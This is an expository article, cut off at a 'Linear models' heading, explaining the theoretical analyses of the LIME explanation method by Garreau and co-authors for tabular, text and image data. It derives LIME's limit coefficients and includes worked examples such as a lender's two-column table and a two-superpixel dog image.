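# What LIME computes on tabular, text and image data: theoretical analyses

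## What does LIME do to a table row, a document and an image?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for models that a user cannot read directly, such as a random forest of a thousand trees or a deep neural network. LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The user gets the formula's coefficients, one for each column of a table row, each distinct word of a document or each patch of an image. A large positive coefficient is supposed to mean that the column, word or patch pushed the prediction up.

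LIME is appealing partly because such a list can expose a model that is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, yet LIME's explanation of one prediction put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. That explanation is a good reason to distrust the classifier, provided that the classifier did rely on the words LIME weighted.

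That condition is hard to check for a deep network, because nobody has an independent account of what drove the prediction. For a simple model we do have one, so we can test whether LIME describes the model correctly. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) gives a simple example: if a model's prediction depends only on whether one word is present, the explanation should give that word a high coefficient. Passing such a test would not prove that LIME works on a deep network, but failing it would leave little reason to rely on LIME there.

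Damien Garreau and two co-authors have studied this question through proofs, one type of data at a time. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) began with tables of numbers. In *Explaining the Explainer*, they applied LIME to linear models and simplified the method to keep the calculation manageable. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), released in August of the same year and revised in 2022, drops most of the simplifications, analyzes the default version for tables and covers more models, including decision trees. Mardaoui and Garreau then studied text, again with small decision trees and linear models. Finally, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) studied images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, which covers linear models and detectors that activate when a fixed set of pixels lights up.

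### Perturb, query, weight, fit

Let $f$ be the model and $\xi$ the input whose prediction the user wants explained. LIME requires $f$ to return a real number. For a classifier, that number is the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation.

LIME first describes the raw input $\xi$ by $d$ *interpretable features*, which are parts of the input a person can recognise, and works with these. In a table row, the features are the columns, each divided into a few intervals, or bins. In a document, they are the distinct words. In an image, they are *superpixels*, small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. A text model may use something different internally, such as word embeddings, but LIME still explains its output in terms of words.

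LIME first draws $n$ artificial inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, called *perturbed samples*, each of which keeps some features of $\xi$ and loses others. For each sample, it also stores a vector $z_i$ of $d$ zeros and ones, where $z_{ij}=1$ means that sample $i$ keeps feature $j$ of $\xi$. The input $\xi$ has the vector $(1,\dots,1)$.

Next, LIME queries the model on every sample and records $y_i=f(x_i)$. This is usually the slowest step. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees takes under 3 seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples, but explaining one from Inception, a large image network, takes around 10 minutes.

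A sample that has lost nearly everything says little about the neighbourhood of $\xi$, so LIME then gives each sample a weight

$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{-D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $D_i$ is a distance between $z_i$ and $(1,\dots,1)$. The *bandwidth* $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls: a sample at distance $\nu$ counts for 0.61 of a perfect copy, and one at distance $2\nu$ for 0.14. With a very large $\nu$ all samples count almost equally. With a very small one only near-copies of $\xi$ matter.

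The last step is a weighted linear regression of the outputs on the zeros and ones. LIME picks the numbers $\beta_0,\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 .$$

The fitted formula is the *surrogate model*, and the slopes $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ are the *interpretable coefficients*. Since $\xi$ has ones everywhere, the surrogate's prediction for $\xi$ is the sum of the intercept $\beta_0$ and all the coefficients. The $\lambda$ term makes this a *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and makes the fit more stable when features overlap. The default is $\lambda=1$, but the analyses mostly set it to 0, on the grounds that the penalty is small compared with a sum over thousands of samples.

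In the more general framework of the 2016 paper, the surrogate could also be a decision tree or a list of rules. For a linear surrogate, Ribeiro and colleagues selected a small number $K$ of features before fitting the coefficients, to keep the explanation short. Garreau and his co-authors keep the linear surrogate but omit the feature selection.

The model takes $x_i$ as input, while the surrogate takes only $z_i$. If a change to $x_i$ leaves every zero and one in $z_i$ the same, the surrogate cannot explain any resulting change in $y_i$.

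The three versions share the weight function and the regression. They differ in how they draw samples and measure distance:

| | Table row | Document | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | the bin a column's value falls in | a distinct word | a superpixel |
| $z_{ij}=1$ means | the sample's value is in the same bin as that of $\xi$ | the word is still there | the superpixel keeps its pixels |
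| How LIME draws a sample | a random bin for each column, then a random value inside that bin | a random number of words, then a random set of that size to delete | a fair coin for each superpixel: keep or replace |
| Distance $D_i$ | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Default bandwidth $\nu$ | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Default number of samples $n$ | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

### A row with two columns

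The tabular version needs a training set to define its bins. For each continuous column, LIME computes the quartiles, three values that divide the training data into $p=4$ bins with equal numbers of points. The package's documentation, *lime package*, also lists deciles and cuts chosen by an entropy criterion. For a categorical column, LIME uses no bins. It draws a value according to its frequency in the training data and records a 1 if it equals the value in $\xi$.

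A lender's model might use two columns, age and income in thousands, with quartiles of 30, 40 and 55 for age and 25, 45 and 70 for income. An applicant aged 37 with an income of 52 falls into the second age bin and the third income bin, so LIME encodes the row as $(2,3)$.

To make one perturbed sample, LIME picks one of the four bins for each column, each with equal probability. Say it picks $(4,3)$. The lender's model takes an age and an income as input, so LIME has to turn these bin numbers back into values. It draws each value from a truncated Gaussian, which is a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training values in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. It might draw an age of 61 and an income of 48. LIME then sends $x=(61,48)$ to the model, which returns, say, 0.30.

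The new age is outside the applicant's age bin and the new income is inside the applicant's income bin, so $z=(0,1)$. The change in income from 52 to 48 does not appear in $z$, although it may well have affected the model's output.

For the weight, LIME takes the Euclidean distance between $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Its square is simply the number of mismatches, here 1. With $d=2$ the default bandwidth is $0.75\sqrt{2}\approx1.06$, so $2\nu^2=2.25$ and

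$$\pi=\exp(-1/2.25)\approx 0.64 .$$

This sample therefore adds the term $0.64\,(0.30-\beta_0-\beta_2)^2$ to the sum that LIME minimises. The term does not include the age coefficient $\beta_1$, because the sample's age falls in a different bin from the applicant's.

LIME's default sampling for tabular data is only loosely local. With two columns, the vector $z$ can take only four values. A sample keeps both bins with probability 1/16 and then has weight 1. It keeps only age, or only income, with probability 3/16 each and then has weight 0.64. It keeps neither with probability 9/16, or about 2,800 times in 5,000 samples, and still has weight 0.41. Under the default setting, this lowest weight is the same for any number of columns, because the bandwidth and the largest possible distance both grow with $\sqrt{d}$. With ten columns, only about one sample in a million keeps every bin.

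In this example, $\beta_1$ compares ages between 30 and 40 with all other ages, younger or older, rather than measuring an effect per year of age. Garreau and von Luxburg remark that binning breaks the obvious link between such a coefficient and the gradient of $f$, its rate of change at $\xi$. This is a large part of why the tabular case needs a proof.

Their first paper simplified the problem in two ways. First, they assumed Gaussian training data with the same spread in every column and took the bins from the exact quantiles of that Gaussian. Each bin then has the same probability, so picking a bin at random and drawing from the Gaussian within it is equivalent to drawing from the whole Gaussian in one step. Second, they computed the weight from the distance between $x_i$ and $\xi$ themselves instead of the distance between vectors of zeros and ones. An income of 48 then lowers the sample's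 weight a little and an income of 69 lowers it more, whereas the default version treats both as perfect matches. They regard their distance as a smoothed form of the default one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* returns to the vectors of zeros and ones.

### A document

For text, LIME uses the words themselves as interpretable features, so it doesn't need to bin anything. An introductory post of April 2016, *LIME*, takes the sentence "I hate this movie" and deletes words to produce variants such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". If the model relies on "hate", its output should change when that word is deleted and stay roughly the same when only other words are.

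To delete words from a document, LIME first draws the number $s$ of distinct words to remove, uniformly from 1 to $d$, and then draws a set of $s$ words, with all sets of that size equally likely. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, either all ten stay or none does. For the four-word sentence, "I hate movie" has a probability of 1/16 and "I movie" has a probability of 1/24. The empty document has a probability of 1/4, because $s=4$ is drawn with probability 1/4 and leaves only one set to choose.

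The weights use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A vector $z_i$ with $s$ zeros has $d-s$ ones, and its cosine with $(1,\dots,1)$ works out as

$$\frac{d-s}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{d-s}}=\sqrt{1-\frac{s}{d}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

As in the default tabular version, the weight depends on how many features are removed, not on which ones. At the default $\nu=0.25$ (the code uses 25 but multiplies the distance by 100), "I hate movie" has weight 0.87, "I movie" has 0.50, and a single remaining word has 0.14. The empty document comes up often, but its weight is only 0.0003.

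In the text version, the difficult step is turning the perturbed document into the model's input. Mardaoui and Garreau study models that use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way to turn a text into a list of numbers, one per dictionary word. Each number is the word's count in the document times a factor for its rarity, $\log\frac{N+1}{N_w+1}+1$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 999 documents, a word found in all of them gets a factor of 1, and a word found in 9 gets 5.6. In the version they analyse, the list is then rescaled to a vector of length 1.

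Because the TF-IDF values are rescaled, deleting one word changes the values of the others. Suppose a document consists of two words with equal scores. After rescaling, each has the value 0.71. If LIME deletes one, the value of the other rises to 1. So even if a model is linear in the TF-IDF values, the effect of deleting a word depends on which others remain, and a linear surrogate fitted to zeros and ones cannot match the model exactly.

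### An image

LIME groups an image's pixels into superpixels because there are too many pixels to explain one by one. In slides that share the title of their paper, Garreau and Mardaoui (2022) use a picture of a trailer truck, which the network receives as 268,203 numbers and LIME reduces to 65 superpixels. The default grouping algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around the places where they are densest.

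LIME can delete words from a document, but when it removes part of an image, it has to fill the gap. It therefore prepares a *replacement image* in advance. By default, this is the original image with every superpixel filled with its own mean colour, so three grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in one superpixel all become 0.4. The user can instead choose one fixed colour for the whole image, such as black. The 2016 paper greyed the superpixels out. Any of these fills may carry information for the model; Garreau and Mardaoui point out that black, for example, can be a meaningful colour. The mean colour is intended to carry no information while staying close to the surrounding pixels.

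For each perturbed sample, every superpixel independently has an equal chance of keeping its original pixels ($z_{ij}=1$) or taking those of the replacement image ($z_{ij}=0$). LIME weights the samples using the same formula and default bandwidth as for text. At the end, it usually highlights the superpixels with the five largest positive coefficients, and the user judges whether they make sense.

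Text and images share a weight function, but their samples differ because LIME flips a coin for each superpixel in an image. In an image with 100 superpixels, about 96% of the samples lose between 40 and 60 of them, and those samples have weights between 0.34 and 0.67. Samples missing only a few superpixels almost never occur. For a document with 100 distinct words, every number of deletions from 1 to 100 is equally likely, so only 21% of the samples lose between 40 and 60 words, and about 10% lose ten or fewer.

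## Why do LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values, and how are those values derived?

LIME draws its perturbed samples at random, so two runs on the same input give somewhat different coefficients. As the number of samples $n$ grows, each coefficient approaches a fixed number, its *limit coefficient*. This number depends only on the model, the input and LIME's settings, and can be calculated by hand if the model is simple enough. The derivation mainly uses least squares and the law of large numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg first derived the limit coefficients, for linear models only. The three later papers keep their set-up and allow any bounded model.

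### From a random estimate to a fixed limit

Put the vectors of zeros and ones into a matrix $Z$ with $n$ rows, where row $i$ is $(1,z_{i1},\dots,z_{id})$. The leading 1 is there for the intercept. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of the weights $\pi_i$, and let $y$ be the column of model outputs. Without the ridge penalty, LIME minimises $(y-Z\beta)^\top W(y-Z\beta)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Z^\top WZ\,\hat\beta=Z^\top Wy$, and hence

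$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top Wy .$$

Both factors contain sums over all $n$ samples, so neither settles down as $n$ grows. Dividing each by $n$ changes nothing in the product, because the two divisions cancel, but it turns the sums into averages:

$$\hat\beta=\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Gamma,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\tfrac1n Z^\top WZ,\qquad \hat\Gamma=\tfrac1n Z^\top Wy .$$

A typical entry of $\hat\Gamma$ is $\frac1n\sum_i \pi_i z_{ij} f(x_i)$. LIME draws the samples independently and by the same recipe, so this is an average of $n$ independent copies of one random quantity, and by the law of large numbers it approaches the expectation $\mathbb E[\pi z_j f(x)]$. The same goes for every entry of $\hat\Sigma$. Since $z_j^2=z_j$ for a zero or a one, the limits are

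$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb E[\pi]&\mathbb E[\pi z_1]&\cdots&\mathbb E[\pi z_d]\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_1]&\mathbb E[\pi z_1]&\cdots&\mathbb E[\pi z_1z_d]\\ \vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_d]&\mathbb E[\pi z_1z_d]&\cdots&\mathbb E[\pi z_d]\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_1f(x)]\\ \vdots\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_df(x)]\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, $\hat\beta$ approaches

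$$\beta=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma .$$

The model appears only in $\Gamma$. Because $\Sigma$ depends only on how LIME draws and weights samples, one could compute it before querying the model. The limit explanation therefore depends on $f$ only through $d+1$ weighted averages: the average output and, for each feature, the average output over samples that keep it. Two very different models with the same averages have the same limit coefficients.

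The argument requires the model to be bounded on the inputs LIME can generate, so that the expectations exist and a few huge outputs cannot dominate the averages. A class probability always meets this condition. Feature selection must also be off, because otherwise the choice of columns in $Z$ would depend on the random draw. For tabular data, $\xi$ must lie inside the bins, which run from the smallest to the largest training value in each column, so the theorem in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* does not cover an applicant older than everyone in the training data.

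Leaving out the ridge penalty does not change the limit. A penalty $\lambda$ adds $\lambda/n$ to each diagonal entry of $\hat\Sigma$ that belongs to a slope. This term is 0.0002 at the default settings for tables and text, and it goes to zero as $n$ grows. *Looking Deeper* compared three penalties on a linear model with 5,000 samples and a bandwidth of 10. The coefficients for $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ were indistinguishable, and only $\lambda=1000$ pulled them visibly towards zero. With a very small bandwidth, the entries of $\hat\Sigma$ can also become tiny, and $\lambda/n$ may no longer be negligible next to them.

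### Inverting $\Sigma$ by hand

If $\Sigma$ were a general matrix of size $d+1$, $\beta=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma$ could be computed numerically but would explain little. LIME's sampling schemes give a $\Sigma$ that can be inverted by hand, though the reason is different for tabular data than for text and images.

In a table, the squared distance counts the mismatched columns, so the default weight is a product with one factor per column:

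$$\pi=\prod_{j=1}^d \exp\!\left(\frac{-(1-z_j)}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

LIME also picks the bins independently, column by column. Every expectation in $\Sigma$ therefore splits into a product of $d$ one-column expectations. The average factor for one column is

$$c=\frac1p+\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)},$$

and the part of it due to samples that match $\xi$ in that column is $1/p$. Their ratio $q=1/(pc)$ is the *matching probability*, the chance of a match after weighting. For the lender's two-column table, with four bins, a match has probability 0.25 before weighting and 0.34 after it. The entries of $\Sigma$ are then $\mathbb E[\pi]=c^d$, $\mathbb E[\pi z_j]=c^dq$ and $\mathbb E[\pi z_jz_k]=c^dq^2$.

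The square in the last entry means that the columns remain independent after weighting. Regression on independent features gives each feature the slope it would have alone, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ has a zero in every entry that pairs two different columns. *Looking Deeper* proves this for any weight that factors by column. The smooth weights of the 2020 paper also factor by column, but $q$ then differs from column to column.

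The cosine distance used for text and images does not factor in this way, because it contains the square root of the share of features that survive. What helps here is symmetry. Neither the sampling nor the weight singles out any word or superpixel, so $\mathbb E[\pi z_j]$ is the same for every $j$ and $\mathbb E[\pi z_jz_k]$ is the same for every pair. $\Sigma$ has only three distinct entries:

$$\alpha_0=\mathbb E[\pi],\qquad \alpha_1=\mathbb E[\pi z_1],\qquad \alpha_2=\mathbb E[\pi z_1z_2].$$

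The top left corner holds $\alpha_0$. The rest of the first row, the first column and the diagonal hold $\alpha_1$, and every other position holds $\alpha_2$. More generally, let $\alpha_m=\mathbb E[\pi z_1\cdots z_m]$, which counts only samples that keep all of $m$ given features, and let $\psi(s/d)$ be the weight of a sample that has lost $s$ of its $d$ features. Mardaoui and Garreau compute, for text,

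$$\alpha_m=\frac1d\sum_{s=1}^{d}\psi\!\left(\frac sd\right)\prod_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{d-s-k}{d-k},$$

where the product is the chance that $m$ given words all survive when LIME deletes $s$. For images, where LIME flips a coin for each superpixel, Garreau and Mardaoui obtain

$$\alpha_m=\frac1{2^d}\sum_{s=0}^{d}\binom{d-m}{s}\,\psi\!\left(\frac sd\right).$$

Relabelling the features leaves $\Sigma$ as it was, so it must leave $\Sigma^{-1}$ as it was too. The inverse therefore has a similar layout. In a row that belongs to a slope, the first entry is $\sigma_1/c_d$, the diagonal entry is $\sigma_2/c_d$ and all the others are $\sigma_3/c_d$, where $c_d$ is a common denominator. Since $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, these numbers satisfy three equations:

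$$\begin{aligned}\alpha_0\sigma_1+\alpha_1\big(\sigma_2+(d-1)\sigma_3\big)&=0,\\ \alpha_1(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)+(d-1)\alpha_2\sigma_3&=c_d,\\ \alpha_1(\sigma_1+\sigma_3)+\alpha_2\big(\sigma_2+(d-2)\sigma_3\big)&=0.\end{aligned}$$

The solution is

$$\sigma_1=-\alpha_1,\qquad \sigma_3=\frac{\alpha_1^2-\alpha_0\alpha_2}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2},\qquad \sigma_2=\sigma_3+\frac{c_d}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2},$$

with $c_d=\alpha_1(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)+(d-1)(\alpha_0\alpha_2-\alpha_1^2)$. Multiplying the row by $\Gamma$ gives the formula that text and images share:

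$$\beta_j=\frac1{c_d}\Big\{\sigma_1\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb E[\pi z_kf(x)]\Big\}.$$

The $\sigma_2$ term measures how high the output is when feature $j$ is present. On its own, it would give every feature a high coefficient whenever the model's output is always high, so the $\sigma_1$ term subtracts a share of the average output. The $\sigma_3$ term corrects for correlation between feature $j$ and the other features. If samples that contain word $j$ also tend to contain the other words, a high output among those samples may be due to the other words, and $\sigma_3$ is then negative. It is zero exactly when two features are uncorrelated after weighting.

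This is where text and images part ways. Suppose an input has 30 features and the bandwidth is so large that all samples count equally. The formulas then become

$$\begin{aligned}\text{text:}\quad \beta_j&\approx-0.19\,\mathbb E[f]+5.63\,\mathbb E[z_jf]-0.18\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb E[z_kf],\\ \text{image:}\quad \beta_j&=-2\,\mathbb E[f]+4\,\mathbb E[z_jf].\end{aligned}$$

In text, LIME first draws the number of words to delete. A document that still has word $j$ has probably lost few words, so words tend to survive or disappear together, and the correction is large because its 29 small terms add up. In images, LIME flips a separate coin for each superpixel, which creates no such link. The default tabular weights also give $\sigma_3=0$, at every bandwidth, because $\alpha_0\alpha_2=\alpha_1^2$, so the tabular formula is the shared one without its last term.

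A short calculation shows that the denominator $c_d$ equals $\alpha_0^2/d$ times the weighted variance of the number of features removed from a sample. It is positive as long as that number varies, which is most of what is required for $\Sigma$ to be invertible. $\Sigma$ is not invertible for a document with only one distinct word, because LIME deletes that word from every sample. Both papers prove that the inverse exists when there are two or more distinct words or superpixels.

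### A picture with two superpixels

The full calculation is short for an image with just two superpixels, a dog's head and a dog's body, though real images have dozens. The network in this example returns the probability of "dog". Each of the four possible vectors $z$ has probability 1/4. At the default bandwidth, their weights are 1, 0.503, 0.503 and 0.0003, which the table rounds.

| $z$ | What remains | Weight $\pi$ | Output $f(x)$ |
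|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | head and body | 1 | 0.9 |
| $(1,0)$ | head | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| $(0,1)$ | body | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| $(0,0)$ | neither | 0 | 0.1 |

The entries of $\Sigma$ come from the weights alone:

$$\alpha_0=\tfrac14\big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+0\big)=\tfrac12,\qquad \alpha_1=\tfrac14\big(1+\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac38,\qquad \alpha_2=\tfrac14 .$$

Substituting these into the definitions with $d=2$ gives $c_2=\frac1{32}$, $\sigma_1=-\frac38$, $\sigma_2=\frac38$ and $\sigma_3=\frac18$. Dividing each $\sigma$ by $c_2$ gives the multipliers $-12$, $12$ and $4$.

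The entries of $\Gamma$ bring in the network:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[\pi f]&=\tfrac14(0.9+0.3+0.1+0)=0.325,\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_1f]&=\tfrac14(0.9+0.3)=0.3,\\ \mathbb E[\pi z_2f]&=\tfrac14(0.9+0.1)=0.25 .\end{aligned}$$

The limit coefficients follow:

$$\begin{aligned}\beta_1&=-12(0.325)+12(0.3)+4(0.25)=0.7,\\ \beta_2&=-12(0.325)+12(0.25)+4(0.3)=0.3 .\end{aligned}$$

The intercept is $-0.1$. Using the unrounded weights lowers each coefficient by 0.0002.

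The coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 are the drops in output when one superpixel is removed from the full picture. Removing the head lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, and removing the body lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. The surrogate model reproduces these three outputs exactly but predicts $-0.1$ for the blank picture, where the network returns 0.1. This error barely affects the fit because the blank picture has almost no weight. If all samples had equal weight, the coefficients would fall to 0.6 and 0.2. Here $\sigma_3$ is positive because, with no weight on the blank picture, every sample that lacks the head has the body, which makes the two superpixels negatively correlated.

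### Sums of models

Some consequences hold for all three data types, because they need only $\beta=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma$. Since $\Sigma$ does not involve the model and each entry of $\Gamma$ is an expectation of $f$ times something else, the limit coefficients are linear in $f$:

$$\beta^{f+g}=\beta^f+\beta^g,\qquad \beta^{af}=a\,\beta^f .$$

A random forest for regression averages its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Each tree is a sum over its leaves of the leaf's value times a function that is 1 on that leaf and 0 elsewhere. In theory, it is therefore enough to work out the explanation for one such function to explain any forest. The tabular and text papers use this approach for decision trees, and the tabular paper uses linearity in the same way for kernel methods.

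The identity also relates the explanations of different classes. The class probabilities add up to 1, and a constant model has slopes of zero, so for each word or superpixel, the limit coefficients for all the classes add up to zero. In a two-class problem, the two explanations therefore differ only in sign, and the second adds no information.

Two experiments checked the sum rule. *Looking Deeper* explained two bump-shaped functions (radial basis kernels) separately and then explained their sum. Over repeated runs, the average coefficients for the sum matched the sum of the two functions' average coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau did the same for text with two random forest regressors and again found agreement up to sampling noise. This noise arises only because each explanation used fresh samples. For a fixed set of samples, $\hat\beta$ is linear in $y$, even with the ridge penalty, so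 reusing the samples would make the rule exact.

The rule applies only to quantities that the model computes as a sum. In a boosted-tree classifier, for example, the trees' outputs usually add up to the log-odds of a class, which a nonlinear function then converts into a probability. LIME's explanation of that probability is not the sum of its explanations of the trees. The same is true of a forest that reports only the majority vote.

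### When the surrogate is exact, and when the model is slightly off

Suppose that the output for every sample is exactly additive in the zeros and ones, $f(x)=a_0+\sum_ja_jz_j$. Then the surrogate with coefficients $a_0,\dots,a_d$ fits every sample exactly, so its weighted sum of squared errors is zero. If the samples vary enough for $Z^\top WZ$ to have an inverse, no other coefficients achieve this. Without a ridge penalty, LIME therefore returns $a_1,\dots,a_d$ for any positive weights, and $n$ does not need to be large.

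A model that is linear in the pixels of an image is additive in this sense. Each pixel takes one of two values, depending only on whether its superpixel is on, so the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui derive for such a model does not include the bandwidth. The dog network above is not additive, because the head adds 0.7 when the body is present and 0.5 when it is absent. How these two numbers combine depends on the weights. A linear model of rescaled TF-IDF values is not additive either.

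On tabular data, an applicant's income can change within its bin without changing $z$. Under the default weights, $\pi$ depends only on $z$, so the limit depends on the model only through its average output among samples with the same $z$. If that average is additive, as it is for linear models, the limit coefficients are again exact and independent of the bandwidth. An individual run still has noise because values vary within bins.

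Linearity also controls what happens when someone explains a slightly different model from the intended one, for instance because of rounding errors. If $g$ is the altered model, then $\beta^f-\beta^g$ is simply the explanation of $f-g$, and a function that is small everywhere has small weighted averages. For tabular LIME, *Looking Deeper* derives the bound

$$\|\beta^f-\beta^g\|\le\frac{\sqrt{d\,(9d+4p^2)}\;e^{1/(2\nu^2)}}{p-1}\,\|f-g\|_\infty ,$$

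where $\|f-g\|_\infty$ is the largest gap between the two models anywhere inside the bins. With ten columns, four bins and the default bandwidth, the factor in front is about 14. If the models never differ by more than 0.01, the whole vector of coefficients, intercept included, moves by at most 0.14. The proof also bounds each slope separately, and in this example no single slope can move by more than 0.03.

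This guarantee is reassuring about rounding errors, but it covers less than "robustness" usually means. It compares two models at the same input and does not limit how much the explanation changes when the input moves into another bin. It also requires the models to agree on the whole box that the bins cover. LIME fills in each column independently, so many of its samples combine values that never occur together in real data, such as an age of 19 and thirty years of employment. Two models that agree on every realistic applicant can therefore receive quite different explanations if they differ widely on such combinations.

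The same reasoning applies in principle to text and images, since it requires only a bound on the size of $\Sigma^{-1}$. But the bounds proved so far are too loose to be useful at the default bandwidth. The bound for images contains the factor $e^{1/\nu^2}$, which is nearly nine million at $\nu=0.25$.

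## What does LIME compute on tabular data?

For each column of a table row, LIME's limit coefficient is the difference between two averages of the model's output. It is the average over perturbed samples whose value in that column stays in the bin of $\xi$, minus the average over samples whose value leaves it. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states this result in a less readable form, which can be converted to this one with a few lines of algebra.

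The theorem assumes the default weights, no ridge penalty and a model that is bounded on the bins. In terms of $c=\frac1p+\big(1-\frac1p\big)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, the average weight factor of one column, Theorem 1 of the paper gives the limit coefficient of column $j$ as

$$\beta_j=c^{-d}\left\{\frac{-pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]+\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]\right\},$$

and the intercept as

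$$\beta_0=c^{-d}\left\{\Big(1+\frac{d}{pc-1}\Big)\mathbb E[\pi f(x)]-\frac{pc}{pc-1}\sum_{j=1}^d\mathbb E[\pi z_jf(x)]\right\}.$$

### The formula as a difference of means

The average weight of a sample is $c^d$. Samples that keep the bin of $\xi$ in column $j$ carry a share $q=1/(pc)$ of the total weight, and the other samples carry $1-q$. The weighted mean of the output over all samples, over those that keep the bin and over those that leave it is therefore

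$$\bar f=\frac{\mathbb E[\pi f]}{c^d},\qquad \bar f_j^{\,\text{in}}=\frac{\mathbb E[\pi z_jf]}{c^d\,q},\qquad \bar f_j^{\,\text{out}}=\frac{\mathbb E[\pi(1-z_j)f]}{c^d(1-q)} .$$

The overall mean is a mixture of the other two, $\bar f=q\bar f_j^{\,\text{in}}+(1-q)\bar f_j^{\,\text{out}}$. Replacing $pc$ by $1/q$ in the theorem turns its two fractions into $-1/(1-q)$ and $1/(q(1-q))$, so that

$$\beta_j=\frac{\bar f_j^{\,\text{in}}-\bar f}{1-q}=\bar f_j^{\,\text{in}}-\bar f_j^{\,\text{out}} .$$

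The intercept becomes $\beta_0=\bar f-q\sum_j\beta_j$.

The other columns have the same distribution in both means. After weighting, each independently falls in the same bin as $\xi$ with probability $q$, and otherwise in one of the remaining $p-1$ bins, all equally likely. The difference between the means therefore isolates column $j$, but at points that may be very unlike $\xi$. With the default bandwidth and four bins, $q$ falls from 0.34 for two columns to 0.27 for ten, only slightly above the unweighted 0.25. With ten columns, the weighted average number of columns in which a sample falls outside the bin of $\xi$ is about seven.

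The same difference of means appears in cooperative game theory, which studies how much each player contributes to a group. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) consider players who join a coalition independently, each with their own probability. They approximate the coalition's value by a linear formula, using least squares with those probabilities as weights. A player's coefficient is then the average value of coalitions with that player minus the average value of coalitions without that player, where the others still join with their own probabilities. In LIME, the players are columns, a column joins by keeping its bin, and the joining probability is $q$.

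The lender's applicant is 37 and has an income of 52 (thousand), which falls in the bin from 45 to 70. The age bin runs from 30 to 40. Suppose the model is a small decision tree that returns 0.2 for any income up to 50. For a higher income, it returns 0.8 if the applicant is over 35 and 0.5 otherwise, so this applicant gets 0.8.

Suppose also that 80% of the incomes LIME draws from the applicant's bin exceed 50, and half of the ages it draws from the applicant's bin exceed 35. Only the top one of the three other income bins lies above 50, so a third of the incomes drawn from outside the applicant's bin exceed 50. Two of the three other age bins lie above 35, so two thirds of the ages drawn from outside the applicant's bin exceed 35. Since the two columns are independent, the average outputs are as follows.

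| | Income stays in its bin | Income leaves its bin |
|---|---|---|
| Age stays in its bin | 0.560 | 0.350 |
| Age leaves its bin | 0.600 | 0.367 |

The age coefficient compares the two rows and gives the left column the weight $q=0.342$. The income coefficient compares the two columns in the same way:

$$\begin{aligned}\beta_{\text{age}}&=0.342\,(0.560-0.600)+0.658\,(0.350-0.367)\approx-0.02,\\ \beta_{\text{income}}&=0.342\,(0.560-0.350)+0.658\,(0.600-0.367)\approx0.23 .\end{aligned}$$

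The income coefficient is reasonable. The age coefficient is slightly negative, even though being over 35 helps this applicant. If the applicant were 35 or younger, the tree would return 0.5 instead of 0.8. LIME cannot detect this because the split at 35 falls inside the applicant's bin. Only half of the ages in that bin are over 35, compared with two thirds of the ages outside it.

The largest multiplier in both lines, 0.658, applies to samples outside the applicant's bin in the other column, including those outside both bins. This contradicts Sokol and Flach's claim in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) that samples matching the input in no column can affect only the intercept, not the coefficients, because all their interpretable features are zero. The claim is correct for a regression without an intercept, but LIME fits an intercept, so those samples help set the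 baseline against which it measures every column. If the average output in the bottom right cell rose by 0.1, both coefficients would fall by 0.066, and the age coefficient would drop from −0.02 to −0.09.

### Linear models

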